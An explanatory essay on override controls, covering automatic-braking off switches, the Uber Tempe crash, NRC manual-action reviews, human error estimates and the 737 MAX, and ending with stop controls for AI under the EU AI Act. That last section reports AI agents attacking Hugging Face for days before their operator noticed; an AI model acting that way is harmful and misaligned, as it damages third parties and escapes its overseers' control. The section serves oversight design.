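eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* takes the strictest approach. It bars makers from providing a control that switches the braking to a mode that doesn't meet the performance requirements. It makes exceptions for police vehicles, which may need to ram a suspect's car or drive close together in an escort, and for low-range four-wheel drive. A maker may also let the braking turn off when the driver selects "tow mode" or activates another system that would interfere with it.

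Tow mode leaves a gap in the ban. NHTSA expects cars to sense a trailer connection, but the text of the standard requires only that the driver select the mode. A driver who dislikes automatic braking could select tow mode with no trailer attached. The warning light would stay on, and automatic braking would return at the next start, so the gap is probably small. Owners can also modify their own cars, although US law forbids dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment. An owner who disconnects a sensor may have no automatic braking until someone reconnects it.

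UN Regulation No. 152 allows a switch that turns automatic emergency braking off. According to NHTSA, the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to turn it off, and it must come back on each time the driver starts the car. Several carmakers and suppliers asked NHTSA to adopt the same rule. Standard 127 also requires the system to come back on at each start, except when the driver has left the car in low-range four-wheel drive.

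The reset protects drivers who turn automatic braking off for a good reason and forget to turn it back on, and it protects the next person to drive the car. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 trips a year and turns automatic braking off only for the ten that involve towing an unbraked trailer. With a reset, the car goes without automatic braking on 1% of its trips. If the car keeps the setting and the driver forgets to turn automatic braking back on after a tow halfway through the year, the car goes without it on about half of them.

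It is less effective against a driver who wants the braking off all the time, because that driver can repeat the two actions at every start. Many such drivers will probably stop bothering, which is part of the purpose. Others may repeat the actions out of habit, without thinking about whether the braking needs to be off for that journey.

Requiring two actions to turn a system off prevents accidental deactivation and adds little inconvenience, because nobody is in a hurry when turning a system off in advance. Drivers use an emergency control in a hurry, so an extra requirement, such as the three-second hold on the Lexus start button, gets in the way. A carmaker therefore shouldn't rely on an off switch deep in a menu to stop a system that malfunctions on the road. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, opposed any off switch but suggested that if NHTSA allowed one, it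 should work only while the car is stationary.

There is some evidence that drivers are more likely to leave assistance on when turning it off takes a little more effort. In the 2023 count, lane systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, after allowing for differences between makers. But there was almost no difference among Mazda's cars. Some had a button that kept its setting, and others had a menu for the lasting setting and a button that turned the system off for one trip. Lane systems were on in at least 99% of both groups. However, the observers couldn't tell how often drivers had used the one-trip button, so drivers of the cars with both controls may have gone without the system more often than the figures suggest.

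Letting drivers turn a function off permanently respects their choice most fully and annoys them least. This suits a function that sounds often and prevents few crashes, such as an audible speed warning set to the exact limit. It is hard to justify for automatic emergency braking, because turning it off once can double a driver's risk of a front-to-rear crash for as long as they own the car.

For automatic braking, the choice between the US and UN approaches depends mainly on how often a car brakes falsely. If false braking is rare and the car reliably detects trailers and ploughs, few drivers have a good reason to turn the system off, and a ban on doing so does them little harm. Many cars on sale probably don't yet meet that standard. For those, the safer compromise is a switch that turns the system off only until the next start, which gives the owner of a faulty car some relief.

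### Where Standard 127 stands

US carmakers don't yet have to comply with Standard 127, and its deadline may change. The rule as adopted in May 2024 applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA estimated that each year it would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries.

Carmakers object most to the performance tests in NHTSA's automatic emergency braking standard, which require a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They asked the agency to reconsider. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024) made small changes to the warning signals and test procedures but denied their other requests. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The court put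 the case on hold in February 2025 so that the new administration could review the standard, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to 2032. The legal deadline remains 2029 until the agency issues a final rule, although some trade reports described the extension as already in force. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and explain how to check that a car can detect its own malfunctions, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Neither change would lift the ban on off switches, though NHTSA is also asking for comments on other technical amendments. The lawsuit was still pending when the agency announced the proposal, according to the Reuters report *Les États-Unis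 proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, published by Boursorama.

According to its notice, which Land Line quotes, NHTSA fears that without a delay, makers couldn't certify some vehicles in time and so couldn't sell them. In NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

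Honda and other carmakers told NHTSA that cars would have to brake earlier to avoid contact at high speed, on less certain evidence, and would therefore brake falsely more often. If the carmakers are right, the standard would give drivers more reason to turn automatic braking off while preventing them from doing so. The tests of 2025 models show that current systems fall short, but they don't show whether better systems would brake falsely more often.

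### The Uber crash in Tempe

A company can also turn protection off in advance and leave someone else to do what it did. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90, came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had added its own automated driving system and arranged for Volvo's systems to switch off whenever its own was driving.

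Uber had technical reasons for turning off Volvo's assistance systems, according to the NTSB, which investigated the crash. Uber's radars could interfere with Volvo's, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands that came from both systems at once. But Uber's system did not replace every function that Uber had turned off.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. By then braking could not prevent the collision, and the system was designed only to slow the car gently and sound an alert.

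The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. At about 43 mph, an attentive driver surprised by a hazard would have needed roughly 1.5 seconds to react and another 87 feet to stop. The operator would have had to start responding almost three seconds before impact, without any help from the car, to stop short of Herzberg.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber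 had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, varying how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but it fits the NTSB's finding that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber afterwards changed its test cars to keep Volvo's braking on while Uber's system drove, which shows that its engineers could solve the technical conflict.

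## Testing an override path before relying on it

Uber turned off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on a person to brake instead. Some nuclear plants make a similar substitution in their fire plans. A fire can damage the cables that connect the control room to pumps and valves, so these plants plan to send operators to turn the valves and pull the circuit breakers by hand. A plant must ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption if it wants to rely on this instead of the fire barriers or separation that the rules call for.

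The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), known as NUREG-1852, helps the agency's staff judge whether such a plan would work. It covers everything from diagnosing the problem to checking that the action worked, which roughly matches the five steps of an override.

### The difference between feasible and reliable

The NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it within the time available. It calls an action reliable only if different crews can complete it repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

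The original 737 MAX had the same record in service. Three crews faced the sensor fault that triggered MCAS; one landed and the other two crashed. One successful recovery shown to a regulator is therefore very weak evidence that an override works, especially if the manufacturer's own test pilot made it.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can apply the NRC's criteria to other override paths in this order:

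1. **Time available.** Calculate when recovery becomes impossible, assuming that the fault starts at the worst reasonable moment. The NRC starts the clock when a cue appears. For a fast fault it is safer to start when the fault does, because otherwise the calculation leaves out any time before the cue.
2. **Cues.** List what will tell the person which action to take, how to carry it out and whether it has worked. Check whether one failed sensor could corrupt several displays, because the NRC warns that wrong readings from a shared source can look normal together.
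3. **Access.** Check that the person can reach the control from where they will be, with whatever they will be wearing or holding.
4. **Working equipment.** Do not count on a control that the fault could weaken unless someone has measured the effect. The NRC generally gives no credit for equipment that the fire could reach.
5. **Staffing.** Give the job to someone with no conflicting duties. The NRC does not let a plant assign the same person to fight a fire and operate valves during it. Flight 302's first officer was expected to turn the trim wheel while helping with the column and handling the radio.
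6. **Procedures.** Check that the written steps name the cue that starts them, and that people can follow them without long study.
7. **Training.** Have everyone who might need the override practise it, including cases that depart from the expected sequence.
8. **Demonstration.** Time a crew carrying out the whole sequence.
9. **Margin.** Add time for slower people and for whatever the demonstration left out, then compare the total with the time available.

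If the total is too long, the plant can change the action, assign more people or move equipment closer. It can also replace the manual action with physical protection. The NRC also allows the plant to argue that the original estimate of the time available was too cautious. A reviewer should examine that argument closely, because recalculating a deadline is much cheaper than redesigning the equipment.

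### How much time to add for slower crews

A demonstration measures how one crew performs on one day. In a real fire, operators might meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke or a failed radio. Operators also differ in strength, memory and response to pressure. The NRC lets a plant add time for each of these factors or start from a deliberately slow estimate that covers them all.

In 2004 a panel of six experts tried to work out how much time to add to a demonstrated time to allow for real conditions. In one of their examples, operators protected a cooling system by pulling breakers and closing a valve by hand. The panel assumed that this took 24 minutes in a demonstration, and the members' estimates for a real crew ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They differed most on the valve, which took four minutes in the assumed demonstration. One member allowed 14 minutes for it and two allowed five.

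The panel eventually agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC published the exercise as an illustration and warned that reviewers should not always require a factor of two. The panel did the work for a planned regulation that the agency later dropped, and its members estimated the delays rather than measuring them.

Doubling Boeing's four-second response time to eight seconds would not have been enough for MCAS. The slower test pilot in Boeing's 2012 trials took more than ten seconds, and Flight 302's crew took 38 to reach the cutout switches. Much of that difference probably comes from diagnosis, since the time needed to work out what is wrong can easily vary tenfold between crews, while the time needed to walk down a corridor rarely varies that much between operators.

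The NRC also says that a pass-or-fail review against its criteria may not be possible when a crew has tens of minutes at most and the actions are complicated. Pilots facing MCAS had a few minutes, and a driver facing false braking has a few seconds. The NRC's questions are still useful in such cases, but there is little support for applying its factor of two to them.

A designer could instead base the margin on the slowest crews in a trial. That works only if the trial is large enough to include some slow crews. If *p* is the share of crews who would fail, the chance that *n* crews all succeed is

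(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 20 crews all succeed, *p* could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 crews without a failure. The earlier illustrative limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000, and nobody will run a trial that large. Trials are good at exposing a bad override path, but they can't show that a person is reliable enough to be the only protection against a catastrophic fault. The designer therefore has to make the fault rarer or give people longer to deal with it.

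### Estimating the chance of human error

Nuclear engineers often estimate error rates that they can't measure directly. One widely used method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which multiplies a base error rate by factors for the conditions. The base rates are one in 100 for diagnosis and one in 1,000 for carrying out a known action, according to *SPAR-H*, an online summary of the method.

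The eight factors include available time, stress, complexity, training and procedures. In the method's 2005 manual, high stress multiplies the error rate by 2 and extreme stress by 5. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10. If the time is inadequate, the analyst sets the chance of failure to 100%.

Suppose a crew is under extreme stress and has barely enough time, but all the other conditions are normal. Then

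chance of a wrong diagnosis = 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 50%

chance of a wrong action = 0.001 × 5 × 10 = 5%

chance of at least one error = 1 − (0.5 × 0.95) = about 53%.

Under SPAR-H, a crew with normal stress and enough time would still make an error about 1.1% of the time, which is 110 times the one-in-10,000 limit. SPAR-H was built for reactor operators, so neither figure measures pilot performance, but both suggest that it is optimistic to assume no responses will be late.

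There are good reasons not to trust the exact multipliers. SPAR-H's main documents didn't fully explain where they came from. In 2007, Boring and Blackman of the Idaho National Laboratory traced most of them to THERP, an older method whose 1983 handbook relies heavily on expert judgment. The multiplier of 5 for extreme stress therefore rests more on informed judgment than on experimental results.

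Multiplying the factors can also count the same difficulty twice, since a complicated fault is itself stressful. If the diagnosis in the example were also highly complex, SPAR-H would multiply by another 5 and give a probability of 250%. The manual's correction for cases with three or more adverse factors reduces this to 72%, which may still be inaccurate.

A more basic problem with the time factor is that an analyst has to decide whether the time is adequate before choosing a multiplier, and for an override path that is usually what is disputed. An analyst who had accepted Boeing's four seconds could have called the time adequate and calculated a reassuringly low error rate.

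SPAR-H also has no separate factor for a control that is too stiff to move. The 20 factors in the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, include physical demands, resistance to physical movement, multitasking and time pressure. The method's data come from plant operations, simulators, experiments and other industries, but the NRC still uses expert judgment for some of them.

These methods are most useful for comparing two versions of a design. If removing an alarm or adding ten seconds improves the estimate a lot, the designer has a good reason to test that change, but the estimate can't replace the test.

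### How to run the trial

Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out most of what made the real fault difficult to handle. A better trial would use ordinary pilots, including some with few flight hours, and choose the crews at random. The NRC warns against picking the most recently trained crew or collecting the tools beforehand. A plant whose handwheels tend to be stiff should test with a stiff one instead of greasing it first.

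The crews should not know which fault is coming. An airline can brief them for an ordinary flight or a different exercise, and leave the fault out of some sessions so that tips from earlier crews are less useful to later ones. Each crew can be surprised only once, so this takes more crews than a conventional test. Later runs with the same people can still show whether they are strong enough and understand the procedure.

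Engineers should simulate the failed part and let the simulator produce the effects of that failure. For MCAS, they should feed the simulator a false angle-of-attack reading, so that the crew face all the resulting alerts as well as the moving stabilizer. The crew should also do their normal work during the test, including radio calls.

Choosing the worst speed and load is harder, because the worst case for one step may not be the worst for another. On the 737, slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn but increases the mis-trim, so the trial should cover both ends of the speed range, with the stabilizer as far nose-down as the automatic system can drive it.

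The trial should continue until the crew have the machine steady and can keep it that way, which for an airliner means landing it. The observers should record when the crew notice the fault, when they first respond, when they stop it from returning, and when the load on the controls falls to a level that one person can sustain. A crew that switches the system off and later feels forced to switch it back on has not completed the override. The trial report should give the results for the slowest crews and the failures, since an average would hide them.

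Surprising a crew with a runaway stabilizer at 340 knots in a real aircraft isn't safe, so engineers can measure the forces in planned flight tests, reproduce them in a simulator and surprise crews there. They have to check that the simulator's forces are accurate. The simulator used to study Flight 302, for example, had a wheel that was too easy to turn at high speed. The NRC expects reviewers to add more time when a trial is less realistic.

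The NRC also wants plants to repeat the demonstration periodically for complicated actions, partly because equipment and access routes change. Engineers had adjusted the balance tabs on the easyJet 737 the wrong way, so a successful test from before the adjustment would not have revealed the problem.

### What regulators did before the MAX returned

Regulators from the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil tested the revised MAX checklists and training in September 2020. They used airline pilots with varied levels of experience, which corrected one weakness of Boeing's earlier tests. But by then, most airline pilots entering a MAX simulator would have had the stabilizer in mind. The trials are therefore better evidence that crews could follow the new procedures than that they would recognise the fault quickly without warning.

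#### The checklist

The new runaway-stabilizer checklist fixes two omissions that mattered on Flight 302. Before the cutout step, it now has separate steps for controlling pitch and airspeed with the column and thrust levers, and for using main electric trim to reduce the force on the column. The FAA says the changes should keep column forces manageable and make the manual trim wheel easier to turn if pilots need it.

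The checklist still depends on pilots recognising a runaway and remembering the steps. The trade group Airlines for America and the Southwest Airlines pilots' union complained that there were too many steps to memorise. They suggested combining some, but the FAA thought pilots would be more likely to miss an action if one step contained several. The FAA seems right, given how easy it was to overlook the electric trim line in the old checklist.

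Some commenters wanted a single checklist for a runaway stabilizer and unreliable airspeed, because a failed sensor could cause both. The FAA kept two separate checklists so that each would cover every possible cause of the problem it addressed. It had tested crews with failures that involved both checklists, and concluded that with the new MCAS software the order in which crews completed them was no longer critical to safety.

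#### The training

Before flying the MAX again, pilots had to complete ground training and a session in a full flight simulator. EASA required practical training in five areas:

- stabilizer trim;
- a runaway stabilizer;
- the flight control computers and MCAS;
- unreliable airspeed;
- several alerts at once.

The last of these covers what Boeing had left out of its tests. The training also teaches crews to use the trim wheel effectively, which they had previously had little chance to learn. Crews will gradually forget a single session, so the FAA also identified subjects for airlines to emphasise in recurrent training.

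The training did not change the alerts. EASA found several weaknesses in the 737's alerting system, which uses separate lights and messages instead of a modern central display. Boeing could keep the older design because certification rules let manufacturers assess some inherited systems against older standards. For the MAX's return to service, EASA accepted more structured procedures for handling alerts, and Boeing agreed to complete a full human factors assessment within the following 12 months, so the aircraft was carrying passengers again before the assessment was due.

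#### The assumptions

EASA also checked some of Boeing's other assumptions about crews. Its pilots repeated several failure scenarios in Boeing's engineering simulator, and the results differed from those Boeing had documented. EASA found nothing unsafe in these cases but criticised Boeing's process for giving too little consideration to human factors. It deferred the improvements to its review of the 737-10.

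When Boeing set the minimum height for using the autopilot, it assumed that pilots would recognise an autopilot problem in half a second. EASA did not think that Boeing had justified this, so it based the limit in the European flight manual on one second instead. A reviewer can do the same with any assumed response time, by refusing to accept it without evidence and moving the operating limit until a slower response is safe.

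#### The aircraft

The new software made the largest difference because it lets pilots keep control with the column alone after an MCAS fault. The FAA wrote that the original design had depended on timely action by the crew, and it kept that wording after Boeing objected that pilots are expected to respond promptly to any abnormal event.

The cutout switches and the trim wheel stayed the same. A false angle-of-attack reading can still make the column heavier, and the FAA rejected a request to disable that effect because it considered the request unrelated to MCAS. It gave a similar answer to a request to let crews silence a false overspeed warning, an ability Congress later required. A crew with a failed sensor could therefore still face a shaking, heavier column and contradictory warnings, but without MCAS repeatedly moving the stabilizer.

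The regulators did more to increase the time available than to reduce the time required. For MCAS faults, increasing the time available is the stronger repair because it doesn't depend on every crew remembering their training, but recovery from other stabilizer runaways still depends on the crew.

### Scoring three override paths

The table scores each step from 0 to 2. A score of 2 means an ordinary person would probably manage the step in time, 1 means some people would or it depends on the conditions, and 0 means most people probably would not. The scores are judgments, and a trial could change them.

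| Step | Cutout switches and trim wheel on the original MAX, with a large mis-trim | Accelerator against false braking on a motorway | Turning automatic braking off before a trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 1: the trim wheel turns, but other alerts compete with it | 2: the driver feels the car slow down | 2: there is no fault to notice on the road |
| Decide | 1: one of three crews never used the switches | 1: the driver has to check that the road is clear | 1: the driver can't know whether this trip will need the braking |
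| Operate | 2: both switches are within reach | 2: a firm press is usually enough | 2: the driver is parked and in no hurry |
| Release | 2: the motor stops | 2: the brakes release | 2: the system stays off until the next start |
| Recover by hand | 0: about 37 turns of a very stiff wheel while holding the column | 2: the driver accelerates back to speed | 1: the driver has to do all the emergency braking |
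| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reviewer should use the lowest score and ignore the total. The MAX path scores 6 out of 10 overall, but a crew that can't complete the last step may crash even if they do the other steps well.

The scores apply only to the conditions in the column headings. If a MAX crew removes most of the load with electric trim before using the cutout switches, as the Lion Air crew who landed safely did, the last step might score 1 or even 2.

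The table also covers only cases where the person is right to override. The accelerator would score much worse in a second table covering mistaken overrides, because a driver can also cancel necessary braking by accident. A maker needs both tables because making an override easier may improve the results in the first and worsen those in the second.

### Stop controls for AI systems

The same five steps apply to a control that stops an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can intervene or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then be able to "come to a halt in a safe state".

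These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It sets no time limit for noticing a problem or stopping the system. A provider could therefore install a button that works instantly and still have an override path that is too slow.

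An incident in July 2026 shows how long the first step can take. Agents run by the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company recognised on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. A stop control could have helped during the attack only if someone had noticed in time what the agents were doing.

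A company testing a stop control should start timing when the system first does something wrong, and should not tell the staff on duty that it is a test. It should record how long they take to notice, who has the authority to stop the system and whether that person can be reached at night. It should then check that every running copy has stopped, along with any tasks those copies had started elsewhere. Finally, the staff should have to undo the effects of the system's errors and do its essential work without it for as long as a real shutdown might last.
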